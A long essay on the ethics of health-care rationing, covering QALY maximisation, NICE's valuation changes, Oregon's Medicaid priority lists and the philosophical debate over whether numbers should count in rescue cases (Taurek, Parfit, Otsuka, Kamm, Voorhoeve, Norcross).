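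Treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, eczema and psoriasis were among the losing group in the sample. NICE acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose from the change, and said it would promote the flexibility that its methods already allow. Writing for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warned in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that patients might lose access to such medicines. The industry has money at stake, but the recalculated decisions support the concern.

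According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, although the new questionnaire and better methods account for some of the difference. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that people in time trade-off exercises think about their own lives. When asked instead what the health service should do for patients near death, many put better quality of life ahead of longer survival.

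The two answers are compatible because they address different questions, but QALYs use only the first. A woman says how many years of her life she would give up for better health, and the health service uses her answer to choose between relieving one patient's migraine and prolonging another patient's life. Rawls objected to this kind of move from choices within one life to choices between people. An economist can reply that the weights only measure the size of each patient's benefit, and that adding benefits across patients needs a separate defence.

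### The moral case for maximising

That defence usually starts from opportunity cost. In the four-treatment example, a service that puts leukaemia ahead of migraine forgoes 12 QALYs, and particular people go without them.

In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord made the argument by comparing two ways to spend money on blindness. Training a guide dog and its owner in the United States costs about $40,000. Ord put the cost of surgery for trachoma, an infection that blinds people in poor countries, at under $20 a patient. The same money could help one blind person get about or save more than 2,000 people from blindness. Ord concluded that, if people matter equally, the surgery is more than 2,000 times better, and paying for the guide dog wastes over 99.9 per cent of the money's possible value.

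The exact ratio is doubtful. The surgery stops eyelashes from scraping the eye, so it mainly prevents blindness, and some patients would have kept their sight without it. Even if only one operation in twenty prevented blindness, the $40,000 would still save 100 people's sight.

Ord's example makes it very hard to defend ignoring cost. It is less useful for deciding between maximising and its rivals, because most of them lead to the same choice in this case. Each trachoma patient would gain at least as much as the person who would get the dog, and most are much poorer, so someone who gives priority to the worse off would also choose the surgery. The rules lead to different choices when the cheaper option gives many people a small benefit and the more expensive one gives a few people a large benefit, as with migraine and leukaemia.

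Harsanyi's imaginary chooser also gives a reason to maximise here. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 230 patients in the example can expect 1.13 QALYs if the service follows the ranking, and 1.08 if it pays for leukaemia treatment instead of migraine treatment. A healthy person deciding what insurance to buy therefore has reason to prefer the ranking, but a health service makes most of its decisions when some people are already ill.

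### How utilitarian is the QALY?

Lockwood wrote that health economists had "rediscovered utilitarianism", and most philosophical objections to maximising QALYs apply to utilitarianism in general. But like Cookson and Dolan, he distinguished maximising QALYs from classical utilitarianism, which values happiness. He called the QALY approach "welfarist", meaning that it aims at the greatest total benefit but leaves open what counts as a benefit.

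Dolan (2001), in *Utilitarianism and the measurement and aggregation of quality*, argues that measuring QALYs is consistent with several moral positions and does not commit anyone to maximising them. Suppose one programme gains 10 QALYs for people who will have long and healthy lives anyway, and another gains 8 for people who will not. A maximiser would choose the first. Someone who gives the second group's QALYs 1.5 times the weight would use the same measurements but compare 10 with 12 and choose the second.

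A standard QALY calculation also leaves out effects on people other than the patient, which Bentham would have counted. NICE allows companies to include the health of patients' carers, but a review it cites of its decisions up to 2022 found that only 4 per cent of ordinary appraisals included carers' quality of life. The proportion was 65 per cent for treatments of very rare diseases, many of which affect children.

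This omission can favour equality. If a hospital counted every effect on happiness, a patient with a large, loving family would take priority over an equally sick patient who lived alone. Counting only the patient's health treats the two alike. A utilitarian could accept this as a practical rule by arguing that few people would trust a health service that looked into how many people cared about them.

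In *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, Küçükuncular (2026) defends the whole NHS on similar lines. The NHS promises equal access according to need, yet it selects treatments by cost per QALY and in emergencies gives intensive care to those most likely to benefit. Küçükuncular argues that one theory can justify both. A health service should follow the rules that would produce the most well-being in the long run if people generally accepted them, provided that well-informed people would endorse them. Equal access passes this test because it maintains trust and cooperation. In an acute shortage, officials can follow a second set of rules that puts outcomes first, if they justify this publicly and limit how long the rules apply.

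The account fits much of what the NHS does. However, Küçükuncular relies on official documents and laws, which cannot establish that equal access increases total well-being, and an egalitarian would expect to find the same documents. The proposed division between routine and emergency rules also seems too neat, because NICE applies its cost-per-QALY test in ordinary times. A simpler description is that the NHS mostly maximises health when it chooses treatments and mostly follows need when it decides who may have them. Patients whose illness has no cost-effective treatment therefore get little from the service, even though they have equal access to it.

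### Oregon's first list

Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes, is funded by both the federal government and the states. In 1987, Oregon's programme no longer paid for organ and bone marrow transplants. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy who needed a bone marrow transplant, died that December. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, describe how news reports of his death shocked the state. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued for covering more people for fewer services rather than for funding transplants. He said that thousands of poor Oregonians had no access even to basic care.

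Oregon planned to insure everyone below the federal poverty line. *Priority setting in health care* reports that the state's Medicaid programme had previously covered people only up to 58 per cent of that line. In 1989 the legislature created a Health Services Commission to decide what the insurance would include, with five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four members representing consumers and purchasers of care. Kitzhaber, in *The Oregon Health Plan*, quotes the commission's instructions to rank services by "the comparative benefits of each service to the entire population to be served". Legislators would then decide how far down the list the state could afford to go, but they could not change the order.

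In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, who were both on the state's staff, describe how the commission made the list. The commission paired each condition with a treatment. It found few usable studies of outcomes, so it asked hundreds of specialists to estimate what would happen to patients with and without treatment. It also held twelve public hearings and about 50 community meetings, and surveyed 1,001 Oregonians about how badly problems such as breathlessness or hearing loss would affect their health. Staff then used a formula to calculate the cost of each pair's benefit and ranked the pairs from lowest cost to highest.

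The first list appeared in May 1990 and covered about 2,000 procedures. Perry and Hotze report that under it Medicaid might have paid for tooth caps but not for emergency surgery for appendicitis. DiPrete and Coffman give the example of correcting teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking. This was one of a group of cheap, effective treatments for minor problems that ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. *Priority setting in health care* says that public outcry ended the method. DiPrete and Coffman add that every member of the commission, doctor or not, found that the ranking conflicted with their own judgment.

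### Categories in place of the formula

The commission started again, this time ranking 17 categories of care. The top category was acute conditions, such as appendicitis, that are fatal without treatment but completely curable with it. Maternity care came second, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. The commission ranked treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, and its members then moved individual items "by hand" where the result still looked wrong. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 entries, beginning with treatment for bacterial pneumonia and ending with treatment for babies born with little or no brain. After federal lawyers objected under disability law, the commission also had to remove the results of its public survey.

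According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), a revised method has been in use since 2008. It has nine categories and puts more emphasis on prevention. DiPrete and Coffman explain that commissioners add up points for healthy years lost, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of the patients and the complications that early treatment would prevent. They multiply this sum by the category's weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the share of patients who need it. For example, a deadly but curable condition with 13 points, a category weight of 40, the maximum effectiveness of 5 and a need of 1 scores 13 × 40 × 5 × 1 = 2,600. A minor illness that clears up by itself, with 2 points and a category weight of 5, scores 50 even if treatment works perfectly. Cost is used only to break ties, so low cost can no longer lift a minor treatment above a life-saving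 one.

By 2007 about 1.5 million Oregonians had been covered under the list at some time, but the ranking may not have paid for this. DiPrete and Coffman report that covering only the funded part of the list cost about 90 per cent as much as covering all of it, because much expensive care ranks high and the state always pays for diagnosis. The federal government also resisted moving the funding line when money was short. Perry and Hotze report that some observers credited a cigarette tax and managed care, in which health plans organise patients' treatment and control its cost, more than the ranking. After the state introduced or raised premiums in 2003, enrolment in the part of the programme for newly eligible people fell from 104,000 to 49,000.

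Oregon's planners first intended the list to set a minimum for every resident, but the state has applied it only to Medicaid and a related programme for children. Some poor people therefore gave up services so that other poor people could have insurance, while better-off Oregonians kept whatever their own insurance covered. Maximising health within a fixed budget cannot correct this, because someone must decide whose care the budget includes before the calculation begins.

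### Bad data or a bad rule?

In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) tested whether the 1990 list had ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. They used rank correlation, which is +1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The 1990 list had a correlation of +0.99 with the commission's own data, so the staff had applied their formula faithfully, but its correlation with cost-effectiveness estimates from published economic studies was −0.08. The 1991 list, which relied on categories and judgment instead of calculated cost-effectiveness, had a correlation of +0.39 with the published estimates. By this measure the 1991 list was closer to a cost-effectiveness ranking, although published studies are an imperfect yardstick.

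Errors in the data especially affect the ranking of cheap treatments with small benefits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tooth cap costs $40 and raises a patient's quality weight by 0.08 for four years, which gains 0.32 QALYs at $125 each. An appendix operation that costs $6,000 and gives a patient 48 more years in full health also costs $125 per QALY. If both quality gains are too high by 0.07, correcting them raises the operation's cost per QALY only to $134, but it raises the cap's to $1,000 and moves the cap far down the list. People can easily make an error this small when they rate conditions they have never had.

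DiPrete and Coffman blame the rule, saying that a cost-utility formula can give the cost of remedying a condition but cannot address how important it is to treat it. This is not quite right, because the formula does give the appendix patient 150 times as much benefit as the dental patient. But it also allows 150 dental patients together to count as much as the one patient who would die. *A population-based model for priority setting across the care continuum* attributes Oregon's difficulties both to a lack of confidence in the estimates and to a deeper mistrust of allocating care by cost per QALY.

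A defender of the rule can point out that the order of a list matters only near the line where the money runs out. At $125 per QALY, any reasonable budget would cover both the tooth caps and the appendix operations, and with accurate data the line would fall among much more expensive treatments. That is a good answer to the absurdities of 1990, but the same conflict can still arise at the line. In the case of the migraine and leukaemia patients, the figures are correct by assumption, yet following the ranking means that 12 people die whom the same money could have treated.

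## Whether to save the greater number

In the migraine and leukaemia example, many people would each gain a little and a few would gain a lot. Some philosophers object to adding up benefits across people even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. Their standard case comes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Six people will die without a drug. One needs the entire supply to survive, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it.

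When a scarce resource can save either five people or one, any rule based on counting lives favors saving the five, and most people agree with that choice. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that nobody has a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them. He wrote that if he cared equally about all six, he would flip a coin. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

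### The case for tossing a coin

Taurek calls the person who needs the whole dose David. His argument has five steps.

1. Suppose the drug belongs to David. He may take it himself although five strangers will die, because none of them has a claim on it.
2. Nobody else can have a stricter duty than David has. If David may choose the outcome that is best for David, then a stranger with no special obligations may choose it too.
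3. A stranger who owns the drug may therefore give all of it to David.
4. Five deaths are not a worse outcome than one, because there is nobody for whom they are five times worse. Each of the five loses a life, and so does David.
5. Someone who cares equally about all six has no reason to prefer either group, and best expresses that equal concern by giving everyone the same chance.

Taurek also argues from friendship. Many people think it permissible to save a friend, David, rather than five strangers. Taurek argues that merely liking David could not cancel a duty to save the five. An army doctor who holds the last of a drug meant for soldiers is not permitted to give it to a foreign friend instead. Since friendship does not cancel real duties like the doctor's, Taurek concludes that there was no duty to save the five. For readers who think it wrong to favour the friend, he adds a case in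 which David owns the drug.

The fourth step rests on Taurek's view that a person's death matters because of what that person loses. He treats objects differently. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because together they are worth more to him. Many people's minor headaches, though, do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine", he writes. Rawls had argued that one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss, but Taurek goes further and gives the total across people no weight.

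Many readers take Taurek to say that the rescuer must toss a coin. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek says only that he "would" toss one. On this reading, a rescuer may also save David, or the five, without a toss.

### What a rescuer stands to lose

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) rejects the second step. He agrees that people may give some priority to their own lives, but thinks this permission belongs only to the person who would bear the loss. David may keep the drug because he would otherwise die. A stranger who gives it to the five loses nothing, so he cannot appeal to David's excuse.

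Parfit also tests the second step with an example in which a bystander can easily save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The second stranger might be entitled to save his own arm. If nobody else can have a stricter duty than he has, the bystander may also save the arm and let the first stranger die. Taurek accepts this. Parfit adds that, by the same reasoning, a bystander may relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony. Parfit could think of no one besides Taurek who held such a view.

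Parfit's answer to the friendship case is similar. Losing someone they love is so terrible that it may release rescuers from a duty they would have if all six people were strangers. Contracts and military service can bind people even when they face such a loss, which explains the army doctor's duty. If David is only an acquaintance whom the rescuer happens to prefer, Parfit thinks most people would say the rescuer must save the five. This seems right, because what people must do for strangers usually depends on how much they would have to sacrifice.

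Even if both of these replies succeed, Taurek's fourth step could still be true. Parfit replies that suffering can add up without anyone feeling the total as a single pain. Fifty headaches spread over one woman's life can involve more suffering than one migraine, though she never feels them all at once. If fifty people each have one such headache, the total suffering is about the same. Taurek cannot object that different people's pains are impossible to compare, because he speaks of one person's pain being fifty times more intense than another's.

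This shows that the total makes sense, but it does not prove that the total should guide a rescuer. Parfit recognizes that Taurek may be making the moral claim that a harm to many people is no worse than an equal harm to one. That claim implies that a million people in pain is no worse than one person in equal pain, which very few people can believe.

Parfit grants that tossing a coin gives David something of value. When a rescuer must choose between two strangers' lives, tossing a coin has no drawback and is fairer than picking. When the choice is between one person's life and another's arm, a coin toss would also give the second person a chance, but the first might die as a result, and Parfit thinks that risk outweighs the gain in fairness. He thinks the risk to the five likewise outweighs the fairness of giving David a chance.

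Parfit ends with a version of Bentham's dictum: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz denies that the second sentence follows from the first. Majority voting treats voters equally, since it makes no difference which of them are in the majority. But a unanimity rule also treats them equally, since each has the same veto. Parfit's view resembles majority voting and Taurek's resembles the unanimity rule, so the idea that everyone counts equally is consistent with both.

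### From one life to two

*Yes Numbers Count* (Pomona College, 2019) sets out the British philosopher Jonathan Glover's objection to Taurek. A rescuer who can easily save one person stranded on a rock as the tide comes in must do so, which means one life counts for more than none. If two people are on one rock and one is on another, Taurek would give each rock an equal chance of rescue, so two lives count for no more than one. It is hard to see why saving the first life should matter so much if saving a second adds nothing.

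Otsuka (2004), in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, explains how a sceptic about numbers can answer objections of this type, some of which Gregory Kavka also raised in *The numbers should count* (1979). A sceptic can agree that a rescuer must save A and B rather than A alone, because that is better for B and worse for nobody. The sceptic refuses to count only when someone loses either way, as in a choice between saving A and saving both B and C.

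The answer has an odd consequence. Suppose a drug can save any one of A, B and C, and the rescuer then finds a herb that makes it strong enough to save two. The sceptic says that the rescuer must now save two people, and that saving B and C would meet this requirement. If it then becomes impossible to save anyone else along with A, the sceptic has to say that the rescuer may save A alone and let B and C die. Otsuka finds this surprising but consistent, because saving A alone was wrong only when the rescuer could have saved someone else as well.

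Muñoz credits Kavka with an early version of another argument, which the American philosopher Frances Kamm later developed:

1. Saving B and C is better than saving B alone, because C gains and nobody loses.
2. Saving B alone is exactly as good as saving A alone, because strangers matter equally.
3. Saving B and C is therefore better than saving A alone.

This argument does not involve adding B's life to C's. But its conclusion follows only if A and B are interchangeable, as two ten-pound notes are. Muñoz replies on Taurek's behalf that two lives can be "on a par", meaning that neither is worth more but each matters in its own way. If so, saving both B and C can be better than saving B alone without being better than saving A.

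This reply keeps Taurek's position consistent but does little to make it believable. Muñoz admits that a large enough difference can settle a choice between things that are on a par. Saving one person's finger may be on a par with saving another's, but saving a third person's life is better than either. Most people would say an extra life is also a large enough difference.

### The extra person

Kamm and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon also tried to justify saving the greater number without adding up claims. Scanlon had a special reason to try, because he holds that a moral principle must be justifiable to each person separately.

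If a rescuer can save either A or B, their claims balance, and a coin toss is fair. Suppose he can instead save either A or both B and C. If he still tosses a coin, he does exactly what he would have done without C, and C can object that her life has made no difference. To take her claim as seriously as the others', he must let it break the tie. In the drug case, the claim of one of the five people balances David's, and the claims of the other four break the tie.

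Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, replied that this brings combined claims back in. C's claim alone would only tie with A's. It tips the balance because B's claim is already there, so B and C together outweigh A. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, revisited the argument in light of this criticism and examined what balancing and tie-breaking mean in different cases.

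Otsuka's objection matters a good deal to Scanlon, who needs a justification addressed to individuals. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether C has a complaint, and she does seem to have one. However, breaking the tie is only one way to answer her complaint. The rescuer could instead hold a lottery in which C's arrival raises her group's chance of being saved from 1/2 to 2/3. Her presence would then make a difference without guaranteeing that her group is saved.

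Muñoz questions whether equality requires that each person be able to break a tie. Under a two-thirds majority rule, one voter changing sides often has no effect, yet nobody thinks the rule treats voters unequally.

He also discusses a proposal by Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman (2006). An officer can send armour to either an outpost with one soldier or an outpost with five, but not both. If there were enough armour, the officer would owe it to all six. Hsieh et al. argue that the officer should come as close to this as possible by equipping the five. This is a sensible account of what an officer owes troops, but it depends on a duty to spread protection widely. Equality alone would not favour the five, since leaving all six without armour would be perfectly equal.

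### Choices that go in a circle

Otsuka accepts that sceptics can withstand Glover's objection, but argues that most of them hold beliefs that lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose four people are paralysed in all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. Three of them would each recover both arms from one pill, and extra pills would do nothing more. The fourth, called Susan in Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek*, would recover one limb with each pill.

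| Plan | Pills for the other three | Pills for Susan | Limbs the three recover | Limbs Susan recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 each | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 each for two people | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 for one person | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Most sceptics still compare people in pairs and think that a doctor should prevent the greater of two serious harms. Each step from Plan 4 to Plan 3, Plan 2 and then Plan 1 moves one pill from Susan to another person, who recovers two limbs while Susan recovers one fewer. On this view, each step is therefore an improvement. But Susan recovers three limbs under Plan 4, while each of the others recovers only two under Plan 1. Since the number of others does not count, Plan 4 is also better than Plan 1, so whichever plan the doctor chooses, another is better. Someone who counts numbers can choose Plan 1, because three people each recover two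 limbs.

Kirsten Meyer (2006) replied that all four patients start out equally badly off and all could gain something important, so none has a stronger claim and the doctor should leave the decision to chance. Cohen thinks this cannot be right when one person would suffer far more than another, and he rebuilds the circle with large differences in pain. He also shows that the argument does not work against every sceptic. Someone who thinks that larger groups should have a better chance of rescue, but not a guarantee, can use a lottery to choose between Plan 1 and Plan 4. Cohen therefore aims the argument only at those who, like Taurek, give numbers no weight.

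But Taurek can also avoid the circle, which depends on a duty to prevent the greater harm, because he denies that a bystander must save a stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm. This keeps his view consistent, but letting someone die to save a stranger's arm is harder to accept than tossing a coin between one life and five.

Ordinary moral beliefs can also lead to circular preferences. Otsuka describes 26 buttons. The first spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain. Each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until the last spares about 34 million people the mildest pain. Many people would prefer each button to the one before it, yet also prefer the first to the last. Otsuka suggests that they may be ignoring small differences that add up over many steps. This explanation would not help the sceptic with Otsuka's pill case, which has only four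 options and large differences between them.

### Raising one person's chance

*Save the Five* argues for saving the greater number, starting from a premise that even Taurek might accept, that a rescuer should improve one person's chance of survival if he can do so without affecting anyone else. In its example, six people are numbered 1 to 6. Yesterday someone rolled a die, and the person whose number came up went to a small island while the other five went to a large one. The rescuer does not know the result and can send a ship to only one island.

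The argument begins with one person, Alex. A die has been rolled, but the rescuer hasn't seen the result. The rescuer can press a button that saves Alex only if the die showed 1, or a button that saves him only if it showed another number. The rescuer should obviously press the second, which gives Alex a 5/6 chance of being saved instead of 1/6.

Now suppose the rescuer must make this kind of choice for all six people at once. In 63 of the 64 possible combinations, at least one person has a 1/6 chance, which the rescuer could raise to 5/6 without changing anyone else's chance. The remaining combination gives all six people a 5/6 chance, and it amounts to sending the ship to the large island.

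Another attractive option is for the rescuer to give five people a 5/6 chance of survival and the sixth a 1/6 chance. This creates a 1/6 chance that all six will live, whereas sending the ship to the large island makes one death certain. *Save the Five* rejects this option because it greatly reduces one person's chance merely to make it possible for everyone to survive.

A follower of Taurek can accept the argument and still say that everything changes once the rescuer knows who is on the small island, because sending the ship to the five then gives that person no chance. *Save the Five* asks what the rescuer would have to learn to lose his duty to save five strangers. It seems absurd that learning that the sixth person's name comes second in alphabetical order could be enough. Perhaps detailed knowledge of people's lives could make a difference, but Taurek's view would then apply only where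 a rescuer knows all six people well and cares about them equally.

This is a powerful argument about strangers, but it is not quite conclusive. A person's alphabetical position is trivial to the rescuer, but it determines whether the ship will come for that person. The argument also depends on the die, which gave all six people a real and equal risk of landing on the small island. Harsanyi's imaginary chooser never really ran the risk of being somebody else. Similarly, if David needs the whole dose because of a condition he was born with, he never had a 5/6 chance of being one of the five.

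### A drug that everyone has paid for

Taurek makes a similar distinction for shared resources. A volcano threatens an island with many people at its north end and a few in the south, and a Coast Guard captain can reach only one group in time. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to go north. The islanders share the ship. If none of them knew where they would be during an eruption, they could all have agreed in advance to save the larger group, because that policy would have given each of them the best chance.

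The agreement is much harder to justify if some people always live in the south. They would be paying for a ship that will go north whenever it cannot reach both groups. Taurek thinks they could fairly demand an equal chance, a lower price or some other compensation. Parfit agrees that it would be unfair to charge David for a service that would always save the five instead. He proposes that the five pay David's share, which leaves the rescuer free to save them.

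Much public medicine resembles the shared ship. Most people pay taxes or premiums before they know which illnesses they will have, so even on Taurek's view a health service may often have good reason to save the greater number. People born with rare diseases that are expensive to treat are more like the residents of the south, because they know from the start that a policy of saving the greater number will work against them.

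### Three policies compared

Instead of always saving the five or tossing a coin, a rescuer could hold a lottery weighted by group size. The philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed a version in 2004 in which the rescuer draws one of the six names and saves that person, along with anyone else the drug can then save. If the rescuer draws the name of any of the five, all five live.

| Policy | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
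|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

The weighted lottery saves an average of 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 = 4.33 people. That is two-thirds of a life fewer than always saving the five, while the coin toss saves two fewer. With fifty people against one, the coin toss saves an average of 24.5 fewer people than always saving the fifty, and the weighted lottery saves 0.96 fewer. As long as there is only one person on the smaller side, the weighted lottery's average loss stays below one life, however large the other group becomes. It is therefore much easier to defend than the coin toss when the numbers are very unequal.

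However, the totals cannot settle the matter for someone who rejects aggregation. The weighted lottery gives David a 1/6 chance of survival and takes a 1/6 chance from each of the five. Whether the five lose too much depends on whether their losses can be added together to outweigh his gain, which is the question originally in dispute.

Parfit, Kavka, Kamm, Scanlon and Otsuka all favour saving the five, for different reasons. Cohen lists Kamm, Timmermann and Martin Peterson as defenders of the weighted lottery, although Kamm's best-known arguments support saving the greater number outright. Ten years before Taurek, Elizabeth Anscombe argued that if a rescuer gave the whole drug to one person, none of the other five could complain of being wronged. More recently, Tyler Doggett (2013) and Kieran Setiya (2014) have argued that a rescuer may save the smaller group.

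In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor (2006) argues that numbers count, but that the value of a coin toss can outweigh them when two groups are nearly the same size, such as 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. In that case, tossing a coin saves half a life fewer on average than saving the larger group, and it gives the million people in the smaller group an even chance of being saved instead of none.

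Muñoz finds Taurek's view "bordering on incredible", but suspects that no argument from neutral premises can prove or refute it. *Save the Five* disputes this. Its argument at least shows that someone who would toss a coin between groups of complete strangers has to explain why a fact as slight as a name should matter so much.

Sušnik (2026), in *Counting Years of Life*, suggests that Taurek's followers could avoid some of their least plausible conclusions by considering differences in patients' life expectancy, which the drug case leaves out. Without the ventilator, Ana stands to lose fifty years and Ben ten, so their losses are unequal whether or not losses can be added across people.

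## Sacrificing one patient for the benefit of others

In Foot's drug case, all six people's lives are at stake, but most rationing involves weighing a large loss to one patient against smaller gains to many others. This raises the question of whether enough small benefits can outweigh a life. A separate question is whether doctors may harm a patient, or withdraw treatment the patient already has, to save others. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that the answers can differ. Someone who would let one person die to cure a vast number of headaches need not accept killing someone to do so.

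### Small benefits against one death

Suppose a health service can either save a patient who would then live 40 years in full health or give 5,000 people a pill that adds 0.01 QALYs each, equivalent to less than four days in full health. The pill produces 50 QALYs and saving the patient produces 40, so a service that maximises QALYs buys the pill and lets her die. Giving priority to the worse off only raises the number of people needed to outweigh her. If her QALYs count ten times as much, the service still buys the pill once it can help more than 40,000 people.

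In Scanlon's best-known case against this kind of addition, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has at least an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if they wait. If each viewer's annoyance is a millionth as bad as Jones's pain, a billion viewers together lose a thousand times as much as he does. Scanlon still thinks the rescuers should free him at once. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, joked that some members of Harvard's philosophy department might do so, but doubted that most people would agree.

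Kamm describes a rescuer who can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Anyone who adds up all benefits must choose the second option, since the sore throat is the only difference. Kamm thinks the rescuer should toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, suggest that this is because a coin toss would give each dying person a 50 per cent chance of survival, which one of them loses if the rescuer chooses based on the sore throat. On their account, curing any number of sore throats matters less than that chance. Curing a paralysed leg might matter enough, so it could justify choosing which of two people to save, even if no number of paralysed legs could outweigh a death.

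### Adding up only the larger harms

Many people would let one person die to save a large enough number from being permanently bedridden, but not to save any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that fits both judgments:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more that person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
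2. A claim counts only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim competing with it.
3. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, each weighted by its strength.

The second step requires a test of which claims are strong enough to count. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve imagines a person who can use his own resources either to help himself or to save a stranger's life. If he is about to become paraplegic, he may help himself, although saving the stranger would be admirable. If he is about to get a headache, he must save the stranger. Enough claims to be spared paraplegia can therefore outweigh a claim to be saved from death, but claims to be spared a headache never count against it. The permission to favour oneself determines only whether a claim counts. Like Parfit, Voorhoeve would not let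 a bystander prevent one stranger's paraplegia instead of saving another's life.

Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent would let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a young adult's death, but not any number of headaches. Another 31 per cent would save the young adult regardless of the number of headaches or cases of paraplegia, and 4 per cent would let enough of either outweigh the death. Voorhoeve notes that the sample is unrepresentative even of philosophers.

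The test is only as clear as people's views about what they owe to strangers. In the migraine and leukaemia example, each migraine patient gains one QALY, and people must decide whether someone may keep a £10,000 drug that would spare him years of migraine if the money could help to save a stranger from leukaemia. A person who thinks morality is very demanding will say no and exclude the migraine patients, so the leukaemia patients will come first however many others lose out. Someone who thinks morality is less demanding will include the migraine patients, so the totals will matter.

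The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that Voorhoeve's principle implies that every existing public health system is wrong, since all of them treat minor ailments while some patients with serious illnesses go untreated. Voorhoeve replies that a few colds turn into dangerous infections, so treating colds can prevent serious harm. People may also be willing to pay more for a health service that covers minor ailments, in which case treating them takes no resources from dying patients. He thinks minor and serious conditions did compete directly in Oregon, and that the outcry over tooth caps and appendicitis is what his principle predicts. But a public that always put saving lives first would have protested too.

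### Headaches and speed limits

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that some number of headaches must be worse than a death. One death is less bad than a large enough number of milations, and those are less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder injuries. The same reasoning continues through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. To block the argument, someone has to find a harm for which no number of slightly lesser harms could be worse. Death is the obvious candidate, but Norcross asks whether anyone believes that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

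Norcross's chain resembles Otsuka's 26 buttons, and it assumes that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. A defender of Voorhoeve's principle can accept each comparison and still reject the conclusion. The principle determines whom to help, and whether a claim counts depends on the claims it competes with, so a series of pairwise choices need not produce a single ranking.

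Norcross also argues that most people already accept deaths for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be slower journeys. Yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Nobody knows in advance who will die, and most drivers benefit from higher limits and choose to take the risk, but Norcross replies that the victims include children, pedestrians and people who never go near a car but die from the pollution.

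The most promising answer is that, for each driver, a lifetime of quicker journeys may be worth a slightly higher risk of death. If so, the policy is justified to each driver individually, without adding up benefits across people, much as Taurek's islanders could all agree to the policy for their shared ship. This justification does not extend to a child who lives beside a motorway and never travels on it.

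In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross compares one death with five million day-long headaches. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. But each person would be better off running that risk than having a day-long headache, and many people accept the risk of driving to a pharmacy to get rid of one. It seems to follow that one death is better than five million headaches. One can avoid this conclusion by refusing to add up small risks. Tomlin reports that Otsuka refuses to add them up when they compete with a certain and serious harm to one person. In Norcross's case, however, this would mean accepting five deaths on average to prevent one.

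### Reversals when options change

Views that count only some claims can also give strange results when a new option appears. Suppose that losing a finger counts against paraplegia but not against death, and that rescuers can either prevent a thousand cases of paraplegia or save a billion people from losing a finger. Voorhoeve's principle might favour saving the fingers. If the rescuers then learn that they could instead save one dying person, the fingers no longer count. The rescuers should now prevent the paraplegia, even though this leaves the dying person without help.

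Voorhoeve answers with an analogy that shows such a reversal can be reasonable. A man with a spare room may take in an asylum seeker or go on living alone. Then an old friend, whom he once promised a room, asks to stay. He may not refuse the friend just to keep his privacy, but he may refuse in order to house the asylum seeker. The promise rules out living alone, even if he breaks it to house the asylum seeker. In the same way, Voorhoeve says, respect for the dying person rules out saving fingers but permits preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia.

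The analogy does not help with Tomlin's lifeboat. Suppose ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and mild impairments never count against a death. A crew sets out to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of saving ten others from severe impairment, then hears that one of the 100 is dying. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim in either group, the mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments then outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn round and save the ten. The dying person's stronger claim has made her group less worth saving, though the crew was already going to rescue her with the others.

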